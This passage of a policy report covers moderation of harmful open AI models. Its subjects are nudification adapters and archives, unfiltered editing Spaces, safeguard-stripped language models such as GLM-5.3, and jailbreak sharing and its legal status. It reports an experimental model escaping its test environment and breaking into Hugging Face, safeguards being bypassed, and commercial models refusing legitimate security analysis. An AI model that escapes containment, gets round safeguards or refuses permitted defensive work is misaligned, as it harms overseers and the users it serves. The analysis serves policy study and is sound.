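According to *Monet*, 40.76% of the harmful model entries are mirrored, meaning that one hub has copied them from another. The study counts every copy separately, so this is not the share of distinct models that appear on more than one hub. One archive site that holds only copies accounts for 8,318 of the 9,760 mirrored entries. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 entries were mirrored, or about 9%.

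Of the archive's 8,318 models, 997 were no longer on Civitai, where they came from, but people could still get them. This is direct evidence that a model can remain available after it is removed from a platform, but we can't tell from it how often that happens, because the researchers had no list of everything Civitai had removed. The 997 would be nearly all of the removed models if Civitai had removed 1,000 such models, but only about 5% if it had removed 20,000.

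*Monet* also reports a mass migration of models from Civitai to the archive. More of the models it studied date from April 2025 than from any other month, and 62% of that month's models are on the archive. Most of those came from Civitai on 24 April, the day after it tightened its rules. *Monet* suggests that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish.

The study's data fit bulk copying by a few people or a program better than they fit developers leaving Civitai. Everything on the archive is a copy from somewhere else, and a jump on a single day is consistent with bulk copying. If developers had been leaving, new uploads to Civitai should have fallen, but they barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The links that developers put in their descriptions to help users find a model on other hubs also point to Civitai more often than to any other site.

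The new rules may well have prompted the copying, since archivists had an obvious reason to hurry. But archivists saving files is a different problem from developers leaving Civitai. If developers left, Civitai would lose its supply of new models, but it seems to have kept both. Checking who uploaded each file to the archive, and whether they had made it, would largely settle whether the sharing was done by archivists or by departing developers. The monthly figures can't settle this, because they leave out any model that Civitai removed before the researchers collected their data.

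The archive's weak point is that it is mainly an index and relies on Hugging Face to store many of the files. The researchers traced 3,820 of these files to 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so Hugging Face's users had little to notice and report.

Hash matching could help here because archivists generally want the original file unchanged, although exact hashes work poorly against derivatives. Wang, Xu and Lin recommend that hubs share hashes of the models they remove. If Civitai had done so, Hugging Face could have found unaltered copies without running any models. It would still have had to decide whether to accept Civitai's judgement, and some of Civitai's rules are stricter than its own.

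Payment companies could also put pressure on developers who make money from their models, wherever they publish. Many developers sell premium versions, finished pictures or custom training, and 43% of the outside links in the models' descriptions lead to sites where people pay for access. A commission service advertised through one group of 668 linked models had completed 914 orders. This pressure would not work on an archivist who gives files away.

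### The editing tools that Hugging Face runs

An image-editing model changes an ordinary photograph as the user asks, so a person can make a fake nude of a classmate without an adapter trained on her face. Hugging Face lets people try such models in a web browser through small applications called Spaces. Users write the Spaces, and Hugging Face provides the computers for many of them, often for free.

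Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these applications in three ways for *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics. First, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produced pictures or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for forbidden content, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

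Next they tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a single request to undress her, with no attempt to trick the model. Seven of the nine models complied.

Finally, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Some 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. About 95% of those people were women. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests concerned someone recognisable, so most of the apparent victims were ordinary people, though some of the pictures may have been AI-generated.

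The researchers consider 73% a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual content, but the figure could be too high for Hugging Face as a whole. They counted requests without identifying users, so someone who reworded a request after an error message may have been counted more than once. People with an innocent photograph to retouch can also use any mainstream chatbot, while people whose requests those chatbots refuse have more reason to look for an unfiltered tool. Even if the true share were half as large, a host could reasonably expect an unfiltered image editor to attract this use.

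France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive two days after the report came out.

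Hassan's letter, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), refers to Hugging Face's reported reply. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and how many Spaces it had removed.

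Hugging Face's answer has some merit, because each Space is a program written by a stranger, and the company can't insert one standard filter into 1.5 million different programs. But it could test Spaces from the outside, as a user would. Bouchaud and Faddoul report in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used the same framework, which lets other software send them requests automatically. In August 2026 they built a system that sent such requests and found several Spaces that would undress a person in a photograph.

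Bouchaud and Faddoul's test checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original, so it doesn't flag every tool that can draw a nude. It misses requests that degrade someone without undressing them, and it can't catch a fake of a celebrity when the user supplies no photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul call it a reasonable first filter. It would be a considerable improvement for a company that currently relies on other people to add their own safeguards.

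### A service and a file

When Hugging Face runs a model, every request passes through its computers, so it can block a result, limit how many pictures one person makes, or switch the model off. If someone downloads the model file instead, Hugging Face can only decide whether to allow the download.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people use an editing tool in their browsers and another 500 have downloaded the model behind it. If the hub removes both the tool and the file, the 10,000 lose access at once, while the 500 keep their copies. Many of the 10,000 will lack the hardware or patience to run a model themselves. Any of the 500 could offer the same service on their own website, but they would have to pay for computers, find customers and take payments, and each of those steps depends on a company that can refuse them.

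This makes the services a better target than the archive for anyone trying to reduce the number of victims. *Monet* found that two other commercial services, which run models for paying customers, offered 3,930 of the models it identified as harmful. One company offered all but two of these. Because such a company runs the models itself, it can't argue that it merely stores files.

Controlling a service reduces its users' privacy, because a host that inspects requests learns what they are doing. Most people would accept a check on whether a tool has made someone appear nude, but they might object to a permanent record of every picture they edit. A filter doesn't need to keep such a record.

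### A few models behind most of the video

Video generators are following the same course as image generators, about three years later. Kamachee and colleagues identified the ten most popular families of open-weight video models in October 2025 and counted how often each appeared in adult and ordinary sections of Reddit, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. They used adult content as a proxy for sexual deepfakes because nobody can count those directly.

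One model family accounted for 94% of the adult videos on Civitai, mostly because nearly everyone there used it. It also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos. The gap was larger among the models listed on the site, where the family made up 62% of adult listings and 41% of ordinary ones. Some popular families hardly appeared in adult sections.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that a few developers and distributors largely determine how easy abuse will be, and that safeguards reduce harm even if they only make abuse take more effort. The contrast between DALL-E 2 and the open model that followed it supports these conclusions, though it compares only two releases, and the open model also attracted far more outside developers. Having few companies to persuade helps regulators. Persuasion does little about models already in circulation, but video models become outdated quickly, and most people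 who want a realistic fake will want the newest one.

Kamachee and colleagues cite the IWF's finding that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large because analysts found only 13 such videos in 2024, and 3,440 in 2025. Some synthetic material depicts real children. According to IWF (2026), its experts can sometimes tell that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never took place.

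### Banning tools by their purpose

The Take It Down Act and similar laws cover sexual deepfakes themselves. The European Union has gone further by banning some of the tools that make them. Euronews' *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026) reported that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

As Bouchaud and Semenzin summarise it, the ban is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits AI systems that are designed to create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. It also covers AI-generated child abuse material, and it applies both to the companies that develop these systems and to people who use them to make such images of real people.

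The first prohibition depends on a system's purpose, which is fairly clear when a site advertises itself as a way to undress women. The second applies regardless of purpose, so a general image editor whose developer never thought about nudity could violate it, as could many of the Spaces that AI Forensics examined. In the terms that Gorwa and Veale proposed for model hubs, the law covers some systems because of their intended use and others because of something closer to their potential use. Developers therefore can't escape it by giving a nudification tool an innocent name, but courts must decide which safeguards are reasonable. A filter that users can switch off may not qualify, and developers of open-weight models have trouble offering any other kind.

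It is also unclear how much of a model hub the ban covers. The AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs other components, such as a user interface. A Space that edits photographs in a browser easily counts as a system, but an adapter stored in a repository may not, even if its only use is to imitate one woman. The EU's ban would then be strongest against services, which hosts can already control, and weakest against files. Euronews' *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) calls the ban a first step, which seems about right.

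Britain has approached the problem through criminal law. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images. It defined a generator as anything made or adapted to create such images. In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools.

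A possession offence covers copies of a model on a person's own disk, which a hub cannot remove. Police will find those copies only if they already have a reason to search, so the offence is more likely to add a charge to an existing case than to start a new one. It may also deter people who would not otherwise think of downloading a file as a crime.

The words "made or adapted" protect the developer of a general model that can be misused, while still applying to someone who trains a derivative for abuse. A prosecutor could prove the purpose from the training pictures, the sample images or the description. Many archived copies would provide less evidence, since most of the repositories behind the archive have no description. Testing those copies could itself produce illegal images. The British government therefore proposed in November 2025 to let approved organisations test whether models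 can produce such images without committing an offence.

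## Language models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face

Hugging Face bans models designed for attacks, yet it hosts thousands of language models with their safeguards removed. When an image model imitates a woman's face, she can complain about it, but a language model that no longer refuses to write hacking tools has no particular victim until someone uses it. Many of the people who want such a model also have lawful uses for it.

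### From GPT-4chan to a written policy

When Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022, Hugging Face's only written rules were its 2021 terms of service. Gorwa and Veale recount that these terms required content to be lawful and not misleading, and let the company remove anything that concerned it. Staff had to work out a position in public on the model's discussion page, where one student reported that the model had answered harmless tweets with a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

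Kilcher's model was a fairly easy case in hindsight, because he had already shown what it did. Blocking it did not resolve how to handle models whose makers disclose less about what they do.

The content policy that followed in August 2022 had rules for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. In June 2023 the company replaced it with one list of restrictions for everything on the site. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) named consent as a core value and acknowledged that the risks of models require more analysis than those of static content. Consent is a useful principle for models of real people but helps little with a hacking model, because nobody can predict whose computers an attacker will target.

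Hugging Face's current policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by late October 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, the policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can delete a model or suspend an account, and an uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

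The phrase "designed to" tests for intended use, so the hub can keep a general programming model that could also write malware. The clause on malicious code is harder to apply, because a model doesn't attempt anything until someone prompts it, and nearly any strong programming model will write harmful code if the request makes the task sound innocent. Read literally, the clause would cover much of what the hub exists to host.

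Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that anyone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas's index suggests that Hugging Face wrote this rule for Australian users. Removing a model's refusals raises this risk, so the company could apply the rule to a great many models. It also reserves the power to moderate kinds of content that the policy doesn't list, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no notice period. Hugging Face could therefore probably act against models with their refusals removed without a new rule, if it chose to.

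### One removal in October 2026

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws in software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Other people then uploaded versions without the safeguards.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the same uploader still had another version without safeguards on the site, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Its title didn't mention hacking, and visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders still offered models described as built for attacks, including one whose makers said they had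 tested it at producing ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

If Hugging Face removed the model because of its title, an uploader can satisfy the rule by choosing a vaguer one. If it had some other reason, it is hard to explain why models that advertise attacks are still available. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, so perhaps somebody reported this model and nobody reported the others. Hugging Face didn't explain the removal, so uploaders who want to follow its rules can't learn much from it. GitHub, which has a similar rule for AI tools that make abusive or extremist media, tells users what it considers, including how a project is configured and marketed.

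Many other models were candidates for removal. In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

### Counting originals and copies

The most detailed count comes from the AI security company 10a Labs. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify these, and it rejected about 30% as irrelevant. It labelled 3,471 as original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 as compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

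At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original model with safeguards removed, and 61% of those had produced only one. Only 24% of the producers also made compressed copies. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest of the three takes requests from the public and is partly automated.

Producing originals became much easier in November 2025, after a programmer released software that automates the work. The average number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. If a hub had deleted 200 a month, its stock would have shrunk before that November and grown afterwards.

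These file counts are a poor measure of danger. About 41% of the models are small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card, and removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable. Models with their refusals removed also don't always comply. An earlier survey that Garcia and colleagues cite found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

To see how people use the models, the researchers searched GitHub for software that uses or recommends them and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document processing made up about 16% each. GPT-5 classified 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

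The 25% figure is the one most likely to be quoted, but it is unreliable. No person checked the labels, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the classifier was wrong. If only 15% of the applications were malicious, a classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 13.5% of the rest would still have flagged about 411. The definition of malicious is also broad, covering content that exploits the absence of safeguards as well as hacking, fraud and malware. The security tools and the nine dedicated malware generators total only 266 applications, so at least 145 of the 411 must be something else.

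### The chance of removing every copy

If Hugging Face decided to remove a stripped model completely, it would have to find the original and every copy. Suppose it finds each file with probability q, independently of the others, and there are n files. Then:

chance of removing every file = qⁿ

An original model has 2.4 copies on average, for a total of 3.4 files. A team that found 80% of files would remove every file for such a model only about 47% of the time. Popular models are harder to remove because they have more copies. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or roughly nine each, and the same team would remove every file for one of these models about 11% of the time.

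| Chance of finding each file | Original with no copies | Original with 2.4 copies | Original with 9 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 47% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 84% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The detection rates are invented, but even a very good team would miss one popular model in ten. The number of copies also varies a lot between models. Without that one producer, the average drops to about 1.9 copies, and many originals probably have none. A team could therefore remove the obscure models quite easily, and the models people want would be the most likely to survive.

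Independence is a poor assumption here, because copies often keep the original's name and Hugging Face's own records link many models to their parents. A moderator who has found one file can therefore find the others more easily, so 47% may be too pessimistic for copies on the hub. The formula is much too optimistic for copies elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues did not count Chinese hubs, private sites or files on people's own disks, and Hugging Face can't delete any of those. Exact hash matching would also miss the compressed copies.

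People can also recreate a deleted model if they can still get the version with safeguards. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which would deter a casual user but would be unlikely to deter a criminal gang.

### Acting against a few copiers

The same data can support a more hopeful conclusion. Garcia and colleagues argue that removing originals barely affects supply, and that supply is most concentrated in the accounts that copy them. Dealing with three accounts would be much easier for a hub than dealing with a thousand.

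If Hugging Face stopped those three accounts from copying stripped models and deleted the copies they had made, the average original would have about 1.15 copies left. The team that finds 80% of files would then remove every remaining file 62% of the time instead of 47%. For a model with nine copies, the chance would rise from 11% to about 30% if the three accounts had made their usual half of the copies. The gain is worthwhile for so little work, but it is limited because the other half of the copies belong to about a thousand other accounts.

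A better argument for acting against copiers is that most developers seem to use whatever is easy to install. New applications built on stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the surge in originals. Garcia and colleagues connect the rise in applications with a separate registry where people can install a compressed model with a single command. About 43% of the applications mention that registry in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models, which the registry offers by default, accounts for 30% of the applications.

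The timing doesn't prove that the registry caused the growth, since people were building more AI software of every kind in 2025. But if convenience matters this much, removing the convenient versions should reduce casual use even if other versions remain available. Hugging Face would need the registry's cooperation to do this.

Closing at least one of the three accounts would remove too much. That account had made 364 copies of stripped models, but it had converted more than 26,000 models in all, so closing it would remove about 70 other models for every stripped one. Asking the owner to leave out stripped models would be far less destructive, but somebody else could then take over the copying, since much of the work is automatic.

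Part of this experiment has already happened. One of the three accounts, which had made 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models after the researchers collected their data. Garcia and colleagues write that its copies persist elsewhere, but don't say how many. Searching for those 936 models now would show how many of them other people have replaced, and would be better evidence than any formula.

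### What the newest models can do

Security specialists worry more about how capable the latest stripped models are than about how many there are. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

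In the results that Vonk reproduces, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a harder test of 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero. One Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

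GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent such use. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

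These results weaken the case for removing stripped copies as much as they strengthen it. If simple techniques usually defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards, an attacker can do nearly as well with the official version. Hugging Face could delete every stripped copy and most of the danger would remain, because it would still host the official version. The stripped versions spare attackers some effort and require less skill, which mostly helps those who are unskilled or unwilling to put in much work.

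The 10a Labs count ended in March 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, so the 3,471 originals were presumably incapable of the harder kind of attack. Later uploads are the greater concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

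George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against attacks, told Stokel-Walker that models without safeguards were "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, conceded that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objected to a hub offering the resulting models to everyone. That objection seems right, because it doesn't depend on the hub being able to stop an expert.

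Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could run teams of hacking agents on a model they operate privately. A company that serves a closed model can notice such a campaign and close the account, but no provider monitors a copy that criminals run themselves.

A commentary in Lawfare raises similar fears but recommends nearly the opposite policy. It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as strong as Mythos on a desktop computer, calls keeping such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle", and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. On this view, removing a model could still help if it delayed the model's spread while defenders fixed the flaws it can find, but nobody has shown that deleting files from one hub causes much delay.

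### Lawful users and the breach logs

The people who make models without safeguards reject the idea that the models are weapons. The developer of a popular program for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped make the removal possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

Some of the demand for models without safeguards is legitimate. Security testers attack systems with the owner's permission, and they need much of the same help as criminals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about security and biology. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Californian startup that began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed within weeks of the original's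 release, and promotes it for offensive security work. Even this company says its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

Wright called the business reckless, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that US companies could sell such access without any regulation. Wright noted that no federal policy required particular safeguards. If Congress adopted one, it would be much easier to enforce against a company with customers and an office than against an anonymous uploader, as was the case with the makers of DVD-copying software.

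Hugging Face itself is the best-known example of a defender hindered by safeguards. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during an evaluation of its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials before the company shut it out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

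Hugging Face's security team then tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of malicious commands and attack code. Hugging Face complained that such safeguards can't distinguish someone investigating an attack from the attacker. The team used GLM-5.2 instead, which it could run without anyone's permission. It described the investigation in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

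Supporters of open models have good reason to cite this episode. A refusal that merely inconveniences a hobbyist can delay a company's response to an attack by hours. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in promoting open models, but the refusals were a real obstacle. The company describes GLM-5.2 only as an open-source model, without saying that its safeguards were removed. The episode therefore supports the case for open weights, but it is much weaker evidence that defenders need versions without safeguards.

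OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, thinks the provider lacked a way to check who was asking. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own servers and that its own security team was analysing them, the provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own technology for this. The idea would suit an established company better than an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them. It also wouldn't help people who don't want a provider to see their data at all.

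### What Nvidia's purchase changes

Now that Nvidia has agreed, in September 2026, to buy Hugging Face, lack of money is no longer an excuse for doing little. If a serious test of one model cost $1,000, testing all 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs count would cost about $3.5 million, or less than 0.03% of the purchase price. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation, but he gave no details. Even with better tests, the company would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, and whether the missing safeguards matter if the original model is just as capable.

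He also promised that the hub would support open models from every developer. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run these models, so a larger, more active hub is good for its main business. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia also works closely with the closed-model companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Those relationships may give Nvidia a reason to limit open models, but it is unlikely to have bought a library of them in order to shrink it.

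Nvidia's planned acquisition of Hugging Face may make the hub easier for governments to influence, because Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than a startup does and regulators can easily reach it. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, too few for the Digital Services Act's strictest rules to apply. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants 100 million, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. With that many users, the hub might well be subject to those rules.

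Delangue argues that the deal will spread power in AI by strengthening an alternative to closed models. But the deal also gives Nvidia, already the biggest contributor of open models to the largest hub, the final say over what its competitors can share there. If Nvidia removed a rival's model, or a popular derivative of a Chinese model, many users would suspect a commercial motive, as some of Digg's users did over the HD DVD key. Publishing the test results and the reason for each removal would help. Hugging Face has not yet explained the removal it made in October.

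## Jailbreak sharing on Reddit and X, and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

People share stripped models mainly through hubs, but they have shared jailbreaks on ordinary social networks for years. In December 2025, Reddit banned a popular jailbreak forum. The following June, the US government responded to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 with an order against the model, which led Anthropic to switch it off for every customer. The model came back about two and a half weeks later with a new filter against the jailbreak.

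### Reddit's ban

The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 members, who looked for ways around chatbots' safeguards. Reddit banned it without warning, according to PiunikaWeb. Visitors found a notice that cited only Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit.

Rule 8 is an odd choice because it protects Reddit's own site, whereas most of the forum's members were trying to get around chatbots that other companies run. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the prompts might have interfered with Reddit's data deals with companies such as OpenAI, but nobody has produced evidence for it. A more mundane explanation is that some members may have done something on Reddit itself that outsiders couldn't see, such as running spam accounts. Reddit's staff enforce the site-wide rules, and they have wide discretion because Reddit asks users to follow the spirit of the rules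 as well as the letter. With even one sentence of explanation from Reddit, other forums would have known what to avoid. Members in the EU could presumably have demanded an explanation under the DSA.

RoboRhythms' opinion piece *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* argues that Reddit meant the ban to send a message, and that experiments are harder to monitor when people conduct them in private. The first claim is guesswork, but the second is somewhat persuasive because the public forum gave AI companies a free, constantly updated list of their models' weaknesses. The companies can still join the places where members went, but they have to find them first.

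PiunikaWeb reported within hours that members were filling servers on Discord, a group chat service, and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no single owner who could remove them. Nobody seems to have counted how many members moved. If the ban worked like those on r/The_Donald and r/Incels, most casual members dropped out and the heaviest posters kept posting elsewhere. That would be a mixed result, because the heaviest posters are probably the people who write the jailbreaks.

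### What X's terms forbid

PiunikaWeb described the ban as part of what looked like a coordinated effort by the big platforms to end jailbreaking. Its other main evidence was that X had rewritten its terms of service, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking. But the wording of the terms suggests that X did not ban users from sharing jailbreaks, which would have been a much larger step than closing one forum.

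X's new terms list attempts to bypass the platform's controls as a form of misuse, including by "jailbreaking" and by "prompt engineering or injection". (Prompt injection means slipping instructions into material that a model reads, so that it follows them.) X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) summarised the change as "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compares the new terms with the 2024 terms, which had no such clause.

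These controls are X's own. X has an AI model to protect because its users can talk to Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the site. According to the text that ConductAtlas (2026) reproduces, xAI's terms don't apply there, and anyone who uses Grok on X must accept X's terms instead. X therefore needed its own rule against jailbreaking Grok, similar to other AI companies' rules.

On this reading, someone who posts a ChatGPT jailbreak on X doesn't break the clause, because they aren't trying to bypass any of X's controls. X's rule on scraping (bulk copying of posts by software) supports the narrow reading. That rule, which sets damages of $15,000 per million posts, also applies to anyone who "induces or knowingly facilitates" a violation. X's lawyers evidently knew how to write a rule against helping others break the terms, but the jailbreaking clause, as CryptoSlate quotes it, has no such wording.

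Jailbreaks for Grok are a harder case. Users can address Grok in a public post, so the same post can both attempt a jailbreak and publish the method. The attempt breaks the rule, but a post that only explains the method probably doesn't. A user who relied on that distinction would still depend on X to apply it. X revised the terms again in October 2026, and the summary in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) mentions no change to this clause.

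Other parts of the terms may worry researchers more. Users are responsible for their prompts and Grok's outputs, and X may use both to train its models. Most disputes go to courts in Texas, and X limits its liability to $100. CryptoSlate quotes the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, warning that X's terms "will stifle independent research". The institute was criticizing older provisions, such as the scraping penalty, which X kept.

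Reddit's unexplained ban and X's protection of its own chatbot happened in the same few weeks, but little else connects them, so they don't amount to a joint campaign against sharing jailbreaks.

### Whether jailbreak prompts break the law

Section 1201, the US law against breaking digital locks, may not cover jailbreaks. In 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption from it to test whether AI systems were biased, unsafe or otherwise untrustworthy. The request was refused, but the US Copyright Office's reasons helped the researchers more than the refusal hurt them.

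The Office concluded that three common research methods don't by themselves violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supported the researchers. The methods are using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a provider closes the old one, and getting around limits on how fast a user may send requests. The Office saw little need for an exemption because it doesn't regard any of these as circumventing an access control.

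Section 1201 also bans supplying tools for circumvention. If using a jailbreak prompt isn't circumvention, then posting one presumably isn't supplying such a tool, and an AI company could hardly use the law against a jailbreak forum as the film studios used it against Eric Corley. But the Copyright Office's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and a judge might treat a program that automates jailbreaks differently from a prompt written in English.

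An exemption would have been safer for researchers because it would have given them a definite defence. Without one, they still risk breaking section 1201 if their work involves decrypting something for purposes other than security. They also risk liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under that Act, but much AI research isn't about security in the usual sense. A researcher who shows that an image model makes fake nudes, or that a chatbot discriminates, has found a serious flaw, but one that can cause harm without a hacker exploiting it. The Center points out that existing legal protections and most companies' rules for reporting flaws don't cover such findings. The Justice Department wrote to the Copyright Office to support protecting AI research.

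Researchers also have to accept each provider's terms of service. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and detail, and created particular difficulties for security researchers. Under the usage policy of the French company Mistral, as quoted by ConductAtlas, users must not "try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters", which, read literally, forbids good-faith testing as well as attacks.

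A provider is far more likely to close a researcher's account than to sue. Losing the account hurts researchers whose work depends on access to the model, and the penalty falls on those who use their own names. Someone who wants a jailbreak for criminal purposes can open another account, and the Copyright Office has said that doing so doesn't violate section 1201.

### How the security industry handles exploits

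Computer security has faced a similar problem for decades. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and defenders use exploits to check whether their systems are vulnerable.

In March 2021 a researcher posted an exploit on GitHub for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released a fix about a week earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and attackers were already breaking in. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours. Many security researchers were angry because GitHub hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products, and some suspected it of protecting its owner.

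GitHub asked for public comments and changed its policy that June. The policy explicitly allows exploits and other research that both attackers and defenders can use. It forbids using GitHub in direct support of an attack that is causing harm. If people widely abuse a file during such an attack, GitHub may restrict it, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and removes it only as a last resort. In Gorwa and Veale's terms, GitHub moved towards judging code by its realised use. Reddit could have adopted a similar rule, allowing discussion of jailbreaks in general and acting against a particular one while people were using it to cause harm.

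Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately to the company and allow time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Without a deadline, the company may ignore the report. Many companies also pay bounties, which give people a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it.

This practice suits jailbreaks of hosted models well in one respect, because the provider can fix the model for all users at once. Publishing a jailbreak after the fix should therefore do much less harm than publishing the exploit, which endangered everyone who was slow to update because Microsoft couldn't install its fix on their servers. In other respects the practice works poorly, because a reworded jailbreak may get past the fix, and the fix doesn't reach downloaded copies of open-weight models. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies'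 models, so telling one company isn't enough.

Researchers also need to trust that a report won't get them into trouble. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wants Congress and the Justice Department to extend the protections for security research to people who test AI and share what they find. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak had severe consequences for the developer and its customers, but not for the people who found it.

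### The order against Fable 5

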